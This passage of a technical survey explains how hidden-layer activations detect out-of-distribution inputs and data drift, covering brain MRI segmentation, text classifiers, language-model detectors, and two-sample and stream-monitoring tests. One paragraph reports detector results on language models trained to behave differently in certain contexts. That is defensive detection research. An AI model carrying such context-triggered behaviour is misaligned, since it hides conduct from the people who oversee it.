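| FRODO | 95% | 92% | 45% |

Using all layers improved every detector's overall result, but that result leaves out the control scans, which came from the other hospital and which the model handled well. The multi-layer version of spectral signatures reached 84% on these scans because it had become sensitive to a change that didn't harm the model. FRODO avoided this problem and had the best overall AUROC, although its result depended on the network and fell to 86% with VNet.

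Lambert and colleagues measured the model's performance with the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between the predicted and true tumour regions divided by the sum of their sizes. If each region has 100 voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and they share 80, the Dice score is 2 × 80/200 = 0.80. The next table compares the Dice score with detection by FRODO and MC dropout, which runs the network 20 times with random units switched off and measures how much its outputs vary.

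| Scans | Dice score | FRODO AUROC | MC dropout AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test scans | 0.83 | – | – |
| Control, other hospital | 0.85 | 45% | 50% |
| Lower resolution | 0.82 | 73% | 53% |
| Patient movement | 0.82 | 80% | 56% |
| Added noise | 0.81 | 100% | 62% |
| Half of the brain cut off | 0.61 | 100% | 63% |
| Extreme change in brightness values | 0.31 | 100% | 97% |
| FLAIR, a different type of MRI | 0.10 | 100% | 100% |

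FRODO detected noisy scans and FLAIR scans equally well, although noise lowered the model's Dice score by only 0.02 and the model was almost useless on FLAIR scans. A FRODO alarm therefore indicates that a scan is unlike the training data, but not how much worse the model will perform on it.

MC dropout was a worse detector overall, with an AUROC of 80%, but its AUROC on each change better reflected how harmful that change was. It was near chance on the harmless changes and near 100% on two of the most harmful ones. It missed many of the truncated scans, which FRODO caught. These comparisons are between groups of scans, so they don't show whether either score identifies the individual scans the model got wrong.

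### Checking whether alarms predict errors

OOD scores carry some information about errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) compared several detectors on CIFAR-10. All of them separated OOD images more easily from correctly classified in-distribution images than from misclassified ones, so misclassified images tend to have scores closer to those of OOD images. The noisy brain scans show, however, that this link is too weak to rely on without testing.

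To test a detector, a deployment team needs labelled inputs from the place where the system will run, including different devices, sites and patient groups. The team can then compare the error rate among flagged inputs with the rate among accepted ones. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 scans and the detector flags 100 scans:

| Errors among the 100 flagged scans | Errors among the 900 accepted scans | Accuracy on accepted scans |
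|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 90.0% |
| 40 | 60 | 93.3% |

In the first case, the alarms are no better than picking scans at random, regardless of the detector's benchmark AUROC. In the second, they prevent many errors but also send 60 correctly handled scans for review. The team should also flag the 100 scans with the lowest softmax confidence and run the same check on them, because a hidden-layer detector is worth adding only if it catches errors that softmax confidence misses.

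It should also report the results separately for each device, site and patient group, because an average over all scans could hide the fact that a detector rejects almost everything from one scanner. False alarms add to the work of reviewing scans, and they could also lead patients to ignore correct results. In a user study by Park and colleagues, people disregarded diagnoses that came with a low confidence score derived from an OOD detector.

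If the model performs well on scans from a new device, the team can add some of them to the reference data and reset the threshold. The detector will then accept more harmless variation, but it may also miss harmful changes that affect the same channels, so the team needs to repeat the test.

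## Does the approach work for language models?

Hidden-layer detectors work well on many text classifiers, often better than softmax confidence or energy. There is less evidence on models that generate text, and the results are more mixed. In both cases, it's hard to tell whether a detector is responding to an unfamiliar subject or only to a shorter text.

### What changes when the input is text

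A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes an activation vector for every token in every layer. With 768 activations per token, a 300-token film review has 230,400 activations in one layer, and an 8-token question has 6,144. Most detectors need one vector per text, often called an embedding. They get it by pooling, which can mean averaging the vectors of all tokens, or using only the vector of the last token or of a marker added before the text.

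A text classifier has a fixed set of classes, such as positive and negative reviews. A model that generates text instead chooses one token at a time from its whole vocabulary (32,000 tokens for Llama 2). In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) treat each choice of token as a classification, although the text as a whole has no class like "dog". Treating tokens this way lets them use OOD scores to look for false statements in a model's reasoning.

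The usual output score for such models is perplexity,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p_t ),

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the t-th of n tokens. If three tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. High perplexity suggests unfamiliar text.

It's also unclear what in-distribution (ID) means for a large pretrained model, because its training data may cover much of the internet and developers often keep the data private. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses perplexity as a substitute for the missing data and reports checking this substitute on OLMo, a family of models with public training data.

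A more practical option is to define ID by a smaller set of texts, such as the examples used to fine-tune the model or the usual inputs of a deployment. A poem is then OOD for a bank's help desk, even if the model saw thousands of poems in training. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) takes this approach. Its method averages each layer's sparse-autoencoder features over the tokens, removes features common in all kinds of text, keeps the strongest of the rest, and tracks them from layer to layer.

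### Averaging a text's activations over all layers

Most text detectors in 2022 used only the last layer. Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, used all of them by averaging a text's vectors φ_l(x) over the L layers:

x̄ = (1/L) · Σ φ_l(x).

This works because every layer of the transformers they used has the same number of activations. They then measured how central x̄ is among the training texts of the predicted class:

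1. Choose many random directions.
2. Along each direction, find the share of training texts on either side of the input, and keep the smaller share.
3. Average these shares. A low average, or "depth", suggests an OOD input.

Suppose 40 of 100 training texts lie below the input along one direction and 2 of 100 along another. The input's depth is (0.40 + 0.02)/2 = 0.21, compared with 0.5 at the exact centre. Depth doesn't assume the data are Gaussian, but it uses only ranks, so an input just outside the training data in every direction scores 0, the same as one far away.

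Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on news topics, questions and two sets of film reviews, and tested them on eight OOD datasets. The table gives average AUROC.

| Score | Last layer | All layers joined into one long vector | All layers averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 92.6% | 96.1% | 97.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 93.8% | 90.4% | 81.2% |

Energy reached 89.9% and softmax confidence 89.7%. Including more layers improved the depth-based score but made the Mahalanobis distance perform much worse. Colombo and colleagues suggest this may be because averaged activations are further from Gaussian. Their method weights all layers equally, so they didn't identify a best intermediate layer.

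They also saved each model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 fine-tuning steps. Longer training generally made detection worse, although the models didn't overfit. We would expect this if fine-tuning gradually removes information that the task doesn't need.

### Combining the scores of separate layers

Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, kept the layers separate. For each class y, they collected an input's scores s_1,y to s_L,y from the L layers and computed

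score(x) = min over classes y of A_y(s_1,y, …, s_L,y),

where A_y is an anomaly detector fitted to the layer scores of the training texts in class y. The method needs no OOD texts. It can also catch an input whose score is ordinary in every layer but whose combination of scores is not.

Their benchmark has about 180 pairs of ID and OOD data, built from 27 datasets in four languages with up to 150 classes. The table gives average AUROC for three ways of scoring a layer. Cosine similarity here means similarity to the closest training text. An isolation forest is a general-purpose anomaly detector.

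| Score in each layer | Last layer only | Mean over layers | Combined by isolation forest | Combined by depth | Best layer, chosen by an oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 93% | 94% | 99% | 97% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92% | 74% | 94% | 81% | 95% |
| Depth | 66% | 84% | 89% | 82% | 90% |

Energy and softmax confidence both reached 83%. The 99% result is impressive, but it is the best of many combinations compared on the same benchmark. Combining Mahalanobis distances by depth gave 81%, worse than the last layer alone. The isolation forest is a safer choice because it beat the last layer with all three scores, though by only 2 points for the two stronger ones.

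Colombo and colleagues' detector had an AUROC of 97.0% in the original tests but only 74% on this wider benchmark, where the energy score did better.

The last layer was rarely the best. For a BERT model trained to recognise emotions, Darrin and colleagues found that the most useful layers differed between two OOD datasets, and that neither the last layer nor the logits worked best on either one. As with images, the best layer depends on the shift.

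### How smoothly one layer turns into the next

Both of these methods need training texts as a reference, which the user of a downloaded model may not have. Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, proposed a detector, BLOOD, that needs only the model's weights. It measures how strongly a tiny change in layer l would affect layer l + 1:

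φ_l(x) = Σ_i Σ_j ( ∂(activation i in layer l + 1) / ∂(activation j in layer l) )².

If the next layer turns (h₁, h₂) into (2h₁, h₂), the four derivatives are 2, 0, 0 and 1, so φ is 2² + 1² = 5. If it turns them into (0.5h₁, h₂), φ is 1.25, and the transformation is smoother. In a transformer, these derivatives depend on the input. Jelenić and colleagues expected training to smooth the transformations for ID texts and leave those for OOD texts rougher.

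Two layers of 768 activations each have about 590,000 such derivatives between them. BLOOD avoids computing them all by averaging (wᵀJv)² over 50 pairs of random vectors v and w, where J is the matrix of derivatives. The expected value of this average is φ.

The tests of the smoothness score, BLOOD, used RoBERTa and ELECTRA, each fine-tuned on eight datasets, with sentences from a large general corpus as out-of-distribution data. In 13 of the 16 model-dataset pairs, the score from the last transition between layers detected these sentences better than the average over all transitions. It also did better than softmax confidence in 12 pairs and energy in 11. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs training data, did better than BLOOD in 15. Smoothness is therefore mainly useful when no training data are available, and even then the early layers add little.

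Whether the approach works also depends on how difficult the task is. When Jelenić and colleagues reduced a patent-classification task to two classes, BLOOD's AUROC with ELECTRA fell from 96.72% to 71.71%, while softmax confidence's AUROC rose from 78.56% to 93.23%. They suggest that an easy task requires less reshaping of the layers, so OOD texts pass through them almost as smoothly as ID texts.

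### Following an answer through the layers

Mathematical answers cause a particular problem for detectors that use the final embedding. "1 + 3" and the integral of x from 1 to 3 both give 4, so very different problems can end at the same place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, therefore looked at the route that an answer's embedding takes through the layers:

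1. In each layer, average the activations over all tokens of the answer.
2. Compute f_l, the squared Mahalanobis distance of this average from the ID answers in the same layer.
3. Average the changes between neighbouring layers:

S = (1/L) · Σ |f_l − f_{l−1}|.

If the distances in four successive layers are 4, 5, 5 and 6, the average change from one layer to the next is 0.67. If they are 4, 9, 3 and 12, it is 6.67, which suggests an OOD input. But an answer with a distance of 40 in every layer would score 0, because the method measures only changes in distance.

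Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and GPT2-XL on MultiArith, a set of simple arithmetic word problems. The near-OOD data were other sets of word problems, and the far-OOD data covered harder subjects such as geometry and number theory. In Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers, the embeddings of ID and OOD answers behaved similarly until about layer 20. The ID embeddings then stabilized after a few layers, while the OOD embeddings kept changing.

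With Llama2-7B, the trajectory score reached an AUROC of 98.76% on far-OOD data and 92.64% on near-OOD data. However, MultiArith has only 600 problems, 360 for training and 240 for testing. Small changes to the method also had large effects. A smoothed version reached only 56.99% on the near-OOD data, even though Wang and colleagues reported the best of five smoothing settings.

The score also does not reliably show whether an answer is right. For Llama2-7B, its rank correlation with correctness was about 0.16, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The other scores had lower correlations.

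### What averaging over tokens hides

Averaging activations over tokens can erase the difference between two texts. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) give an example with two tokens per text and two activations per token. ID texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1). OOD texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). The average is about (0, 0) in both cases, so no score computed from it can separate the two kinds of text.

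Their remedy is attention pooling, which gives more weight to tokens that match a learned direction w:

pooled vector = Σ_s softmax(β · wᵀz_s) · z_s,

where z_s is the vector of token s and β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the pooled vector is about (0.96, 0.96). The OOD tokens get equal weights, and their pooled vector is (0, 0). AP-OOD learns several such directions from ID texts and adds up the squared differences between an input and the training corpus along them.

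Hofmann and colleagues tested this on PEGASUS, a summarisation model trained on BBC news. With token embeddings from the model's encoder, AP-OOD's average AUROC over four OOD datasets was 98.91%, compared with 88.44% for the Mahalanobis distance on averaged tokens. Most of the difference came from other news articles. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, AP-OOD reached 97.48% and the Mahalanobis distance 68.95%, while on Reddit posts both were above 98%. Averaging seems to lose only the subtle differences between texts.

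The gain was much smaller for a translation model, where FPR95 fell from 77.08% with the best earlier method to 70.37% with AP-OOD. AP-OOD doesn't combine several layers, so its success is evidence for making better use of tokens, not for using intermediate layers.

A different kind of experiment supports using every token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares classifiers trained on hidden activations to recognise high-stakes conversations. On a new dataset, the three that used every token scored 0.737 to 0.774, and the two that used only the last token scored about 0.69. These classifiers recognise a labelled category rather than detect shift, but they also require a choice of how to pool activations across tokens.

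### Hidden states or perplexity?

The table compares AUROC for perplexity, a Mahalanobis distance computed from averaged tokens, and a more specialised hidden-state score. For PEGASUS and Pythia, the specialised score is AP-OOD. For Llama 2 and GPT-2, it is the trajectory score, and the Mahalanobis distance uses the embedding of the question.

| Model and ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | Mahalanobis | Specialised score |
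|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEGASUS, BBC news | four other sources | 63.75% | 88.44% | 98.91% |
| Llama2-7B, arithmetic | far | 85.64% | 75.89% | 98.76% |
| Llama2-7B, arithmetic | near | 59.35% | 60.33% | 92.64% |
| GPT2-XL, arithmetic | far | 80.82% | 86.26% | 93.47% |
| GPT2-XL, arithmetic | near | 73.74% | 83.22% | 94.86% |
| Pythia-160M, the Pile | other text | 77.59% | 67.81% | 86.67% |

Perplexity trailed the hidden-state scores by the widest margin on summaries. On articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, its AUROC was 41.65%, so summaries of these unfamiliar articles usually had lower perplexity than summaries of BBC articles. This may be due to a failure that Hofmann and colleagues describe, in which a model trained on BBC articles responds to a CNN article with a stock sentence about image copyright. Such a sentence is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity even when it is useless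 as a summary.

Perplexity beat the Mahalanobis distance by almost 10 points on Pythia-160M, a general language model trained on the Pile, which mixes web pages, books, code and other sources. A single mean and covariance probably describe such a mixture poorly, whereas perplexity uses what the model has learned about which tokens follow which. The result matters because most large language models also learn from broad mixtures. AP-OOD still did better than perplexity, but Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards, so we can't assume that AP-OOD's advantage holds for much larger models.

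Results can also vary sharply between models. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports tests on models trained to behave differently in certain contexts. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 72.6% at layer 25 of a Mistral model but averaged only 54.9% across layers. For a Meta model, the average was 52.5%, barely better than chance. Detecting a change in a model's behaviour may be harder than telling BBC news from Reddit posts.

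It's also unclear which layers to use in models that generate text. The closest evidence comes from hallucination detection, a different task. Detectors in *DRIFT* (2026) worked best at about layer 20 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, but in *HIDE and Seek* (2025) the choice of layer made little difference to the results for Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

Output scores also have a practical advantage. Perplexity, for example, needs only the token probabilities. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) points out that many models don't give users access to their hidden layers, and that scores from these layers can require a lot of computation even when users do have access.

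### Topic, style, length or unfamiliarity?

Jelenić and colleagues ran two tests that partly separate a change of content from a change of appearance. For semantic shift, they trained on half of the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and used the other half as OOD data. For covariate shift, they trained on film reviews labelled positive or negative and used Yelp reviews, which have the same two classes, as OOD data. The table gives AUROC.

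| Model and shift | Softmax | Energy | Mahalanobis | BLOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, new topics | 69.46% | 69.41% | 72.03% | 61.61% |
| RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 54.26% | 50.17% | 59.40% | 62.70% |
| ELECTRA, new topics | 63.17% | 60.92% | 64.22% | 62.49% |
| ELECTRA, Yelp reviews | 42.96% | 38.68% | 39.31% | 59.35% |

The Mahalanobis distance was slightly better than softmax confidence on new topics, while BLOOD was best on the Yelp reviews. All these values are low compared with those on very different texts.

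The classifiers were more accurate on the Yelp reviews than on the film reviews they were trained on, probably because the Yelp reviews are longer and contain more clues. A low AUROC for softmax confidence in detecting this shift is therefore not a failure if the goal is to predict errors. A BLOOD alarm on the Yelp reviews would correctly detect the shift, but it would be misleading if users took it as a warning that the classifier was making more mistakes.

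Length can also affect a detector directly. If token activations vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their average over n tokens has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 for a review of 100 tokens and 0.5 for a question of 4 tokens. A detector fitted to the reviews would place a typical question about 5 standard deviations from the mean, even if every token in it is ordinary. A detector fitted to the questions would rate a typical review as more normal than the questions themselves. Real tokens are correlated, which weakens the effect, but a detector could still be measuring length when it appears to measure unfamiliarity.

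The large benchmarks don't rule this out, because film reviews, news posts and questions differ in topic, style and length all at once. Some of Darrin and colleagues' pairs are also questionable as examples of OOD data. One pair is two sets of film reviews, so a classifier trained on either could reasonably be used on the other. Another pair, TREC with 6 labels and TREC with 50, appears to use the same questions with coarser and finer labels, so a good detector should score about 50% on it.

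The mathematical tests don't separate difficulty from unfamiliarity. Wang and colleagues counted a dataset as OOD if its problems were beyond the original model's abilities, so their detector may be responding to hard problems rather than new ones. They also found that a general-purpose text embedding gave "2+3+4=?" a higher similarity score with "x^2\*y^3\*x^4=?" (0.83) than with "8-0+9=?" (0.65). People would find the two arithmetic problems much more alike, but the embedding seems to depend heavily on shared symbols.

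A better test would change one property at a time. Researchers could cut ID and OOD texts to the same number of tokens, rewrite ID texts in another style without changing their meaning, and choose texts on new topics from the same source. They should also test a score based only on token count. If that score performs nearly as well as the hidden-layer detector, as the smoothness score did on badly resized images, a high AUROC is weak evidence that the detector recognises unfamiliar content.

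## How can hidden layers reveal drift in a whole stream of inputs?

A detector that judges inputs one at a time can miss a change that is small but affects every input, such as a new scanner that makes all its images slightly brighter. A test on a whole batch of recent inputs can find such a change, because random differences between inputs average out while the change does not.

Suppose the new scanner raises one channel's activation by 0.1 standard deviations. A detector that used only this channel on single scans would have an AUROC of about 53%, barely better than chance. But the mean over n independent inputs varies less, with a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single input, or 0.02 for 2,500 inputs. The batch mean is then 0.1/0.02 = 5 standard deviations from normal, which would happen by chance in fewer than one batch in a million. If we estimate the normal mean from another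 2,500 inputs instead of knowing it exactly, the difference falls to 3.5 standard deviations, which is still strong evidence.

Batch tests are worse at finding rare unusual inputs. The fox from the earlier example was 4.5 standard deviations above the mean in the fur channel. In a batch with 99 ordinary dogs, it would raise the batch mean by only 0.045 standard deviations, which gives a z-value of 0.45.

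### From activations to a two-sample test

A two-sample test estimates how likely it is that two sets of data would differ as much as they do if they came from the same distribution. To apply one to a hidden layer:

1. Run a reference set of held-out ID images through the network and record the layer's activations.
2. Record the same layer's activations for a batch of new inputs.
3. Reduce both sets to fewer dimensions, for instance by averaging each channel and keeping the 32 directions in which the reference data vary most.
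4. Run the test, which gives a p-value.
5. If there are several tests, correct for their number.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test handles one dimension at a time. For every value v, it compares the share of reference inputs at or below v with the share of new inputs at or below v, and keeps the largest difference:

D = max over v of |F_ref(v) − F_new(v)|.

If 70% of the reference images but only 50% of the new ones have an activation of at most 1.0, D is at least 0.2. The test can also detect a change in spread that leaves the mean unchanged.

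Testing more dimensions raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing more layers does. With 32 independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 each, 81% of ordinary batches trigger at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving about 0.0016 here. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even if the dimensions are correlated, but it makes small shifts harder to detect. For 512 channels the threshold is about 0.0001, and testing more layers lowers it further unless we use one of the rules for combining p-values described earlier.

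Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the dimensions together. It uses a similarity k between two activation vectors, such as exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets the scale:

MMD² = mean k(ref, ref) + mean k(new, new) − 2 · mean k(ref, new).

If the reference and new sets come from the same distribution, inputs are as similar across the sets as within them, and the terms of MMD² cancel on average. Suppose half the reference images have activations of (0, 0) in two channels and half have (1, 1), while the new images are split evenly between (0, 1) and (1, 0). Each channel is still 0 for half the images and 1 for the rest, so a KS test on either channel finds no difference. With σ = 1, the average similarity is 0.568 within each set and 0.368 between them, so MMD² = 0.568 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.40.

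To get a p-value, we randomly split all the inputs into two groups many times and count how often the MMD² is at least as large as it was for the original groups.

### Softmax outputs did best in the main benchmark

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) is the standard comparison of these tests. Rabanser and colleagues simulated shifts in MNIST's handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10. The shifts included noise at three strengths; rotation, movement and zoom at three strengths; adversarial images; and three changes in the mix of classes, two of them combined with altered images. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or all of the relevant images, and batches ranged from 10 to 10,000 images.

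They ran the tests on raw pixels, principal components, random projections, the codes of two autoencoders (one trained and one with random weights), and the softmax outputs and predicted classes of a ResNet-18. They also trained a domain classifier, a network that learns to tell reference images from new ones. For some of these methods, the table gives the share of shifts detected at a 5% significance level.

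| Data and test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, KS | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Untrained autoencoder, KS | 12% | 33% | 56% | 77% |
| Raw pixels, KS | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| Softmax outputs, MMD | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues report that KS tests on the softmax outputs detected shift best overall. But this is weak evidence against hidden layers, because they didn't test any hidden layer of the classifier. They did test codes from the hidden layers of autoencoders, but those are separate networks that weren't trained on the class labels. The ranking also depended on the test, since MMD detected fewer shifts from the softmax outputs than from the untrained autoencoder's codes at every batch size.

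The mix of shifts also favoured tests on the classifier's outputs. Three of the ten types changed how common the classes were, and a fourth used adversarial images, which are made to change the classifier's answer. On the weakest noise, the softmax test detected only 10% of shifts, even with 10,000 images.

Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022) repeated the benchmark in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, using a test that learns from half of the data how the two sets differ. With 10,000 images, it detected the weakest noise in 80% of cases from raw pixels but in only 3% from softmax outputs, no more than we would expect from false alarms. It detected the mildest rotations and movements in 83% of cases from pixels and 100% from softmax outputs. The classifier's output had lost nearly all trace of the noise, but a layer closer to the input might still reveal it.

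### The same tests on the classifier's own layers

Arnal, Hensel and colleagues (2023) filled this gap with *MAGDiff*. They kept the KS test and the Bonferroni correction but replaced the ten softmax probabilities with ten distances computed from a dense layer, in which every activation feeds into every output. The method multiplies each incoming activation by the weight of each of its connections, then measures how far these products are from each class's average.

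The products of weights and activations contain more information than the sums the layer passes on. If the logit for "dog" is 2h₁ − 2h₂, the activations (1, 0) and (4, 3) both give a logit of 2, but their products are (2, 0) and (8, −6).

Averaged over five image datasets and three kinds of shift (noise, blur and geometric changes), the new test detected 40.7% of shifts with 100 images and 80.4% with 1,000. The softmax version detected 24.7% and 59.2%. False alarms stayed below 5%. For two of the datasets, the networks had several dense layers to compare:

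| Data | Softmax | Last dense layer | Second from last | Third from last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25.1% | 51.9% | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 46.2% | 44.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |

Drift detection improved on both datasets with layers further from the output, though on Fashion-MNIST the last dense layer was slightly worse than softmax. These networks were small, and all three layers came after the convolutional ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether layers that detect edges would do better still. Arnal and colleagues also found no improvement over softmax when only the mix of classes changed.

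The same division appears in medical imaging. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compared KS tests on a classifier's outputs with MMD tests on the last layer of several image encoders, including the classifier's own. The output test was better at detecting a change in how common a disease was. But when they changed the mix of mammography scanners, the output test detected only 25% of shifts with 250 examinations, while MMD detected at least 80% with every encoder except one with random weights.

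Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested two chest X-ray classifiers under 30 image changes, such as blur and altered contrast. Each test compared 200 reference images with 200 new ones. MMD detected 97% of the changes using 64 principal components of the penultimate layer, and 52% using the logits. This is good evidence that the penultimate layer is more sensitive than the output, but, like the mammography results, it doesn't cover earlier layers.

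### Monitoring a stream day after day

*CAMEO* (2026), a system for diagnosing skin conditions, includes a drift check that does use earlier layers. It averages the channels at two intermediate stages of a convolutional network, and finds the 64 directions in which 1,500 training images vary most. For each new image, it computes

R² = 1 − (squared distance from the training mean outside these directions) / (total squared distance from the training mean).

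If the total is 100 and 20 of it lies outside the 64 directions, R² is 0.8. A low R² suggests unfamiliar features, but a shift along the 64 main directions would raise it. The system therefore also calculates how many standard deviations each channel's mean has moved over the whole set of new images, and reports the average absolute shift across channels.

This second number is never exactly zero. Even without drift, the mean of 100 independent images differs from the true mean by about 0.08 standard deviations on average, so an engineer has to compare the number with values from ordinary batches of the same size.

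A fixed threshold that ignores batch size can raise many false alarms when batches are small. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a table of census data with no drift. One popular measure, the population stability index, sorts each feature's values into ten bins and compares the share in each bin between the reference data and a new batch. With its usual threshold, it raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 people, on 12.2 days on average with batches of 150, and on 0.4 days with batches of 250. These data didn't come from hidden layers, but small batches would cause the same problem there.

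False alarms also build up over time. A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 79% chance of at least one in 30 independent days. (Singh's text credits the Bonferroni correction with a large reduction in false alarms, but the paper's tables list the same counts with and without it.)

Monitors for streams use two measures. The average run length is the average number of inputs between false alarms, and the detection delay is the time from the start of the drift to the alarm. A stricter threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays detection. In *Sequential Drift Detection in Deep Learning Classifiers*, Ackerman and Dube (2020) applied this approach to a classifier's hidden activations and scored methods on both false alarms and detection speed.

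*Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) describes a version of MMD for streams with a guaranteed average run length. In one test, the stream switched from handwritten zeros to another digit after 512 images. The monitor reliably detected every switch within the next 1,024 images, except the switch to fives when the guaranteed average run length was 100,000.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) reports detection delays for a system that predicts movement. When the kind of drift was unknown, an MMD monitor took 16.7 time steps to detect it, and a robust version of CUSUM, a classic method that adds up evidence until it crosses a threshold, took 16.4. Both monitors had the same average time to a false alarm. These experiments compare ways of testing a stream, so they don't show which layer would give the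 shortest delay.

### What an alarm leaves open

Because a positive test doesn't identify which inputs changed, Rabanser and colleagues suggest ranking the new inputs by how confidently a domain classifier separates them from the reference set. When they compared MNIST's original training and test sets, which should come from the same distribution, the test found a difference. The ranking pointed to the digit 6, which leans slightly further to the right in the training images.

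A batch of ordinary inputs in unusual proportions can also trigger an alarm. If 10% of the training images show dogs and 40% of today's images do, the activations differ even though the dogs look like those in training. Roschewitz and colleagues check for this by estimating how common each class is in the new batch and resampling the reference set to match. If the features still differ, the appearance of the images must have changed too.

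An alarm also doesn't mean that accuracy fell, since a change can be harmless. Badea and colleagues showed this by moving each classifier's penultimate activations by three different amounts along a direction that the output layer ignores. These shifts could not have changed any diagnosis, but the test on the penultimate layer raised an alarm all six times, while the test on the logits raised none.

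For real changes to the images, the best layer for predicting harm depended on the measure of harm. Scores based on the outputs best predicted increases in the Brier score, the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. MMD on the penultimate layer best predicted losses in AUROC for the diagnoses.

Monitors can also miss a drop in performance. In one simulation from *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while KS tests and two other monitors raised no reliable alarm. Hidden layers can't reveal the extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same and only their correct labels change, because every activation stays the same too.

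The only remedy is to label some of the new inputs. Rabanser and colleagues propose starting with those that the domain classifier finds most different. Low accuracy on these inputs can be a sign that the shift is harmful, but accuracy on the whole batch may be higher.

The p-value can be wrong if successive inputs aren't independent. Suppose 2,500 video frames consist of 250 scenes with ten nearly identical frames each. The batch mean then has a standard deviation of about 0.063, rather than the 0.02 expected for independent frames, so a shift of 0.1 has a z-value of only 1.6. A test that treats the frames as independent would raise a false alarm in about 54% of ordinary batches instead of the intended 5%.

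Rabanser and colleagues left correlated streams for future work. When inputs come in known groups, a permutation test can shuffle whole groups instead of single inputs. Roschewitz and colleagues did this for mammograms, keeping the four images from each examination together. A continuous video has no such groups, so an engineer would have to divide it into blocks long enough that neighboring blocks are nearly independent.
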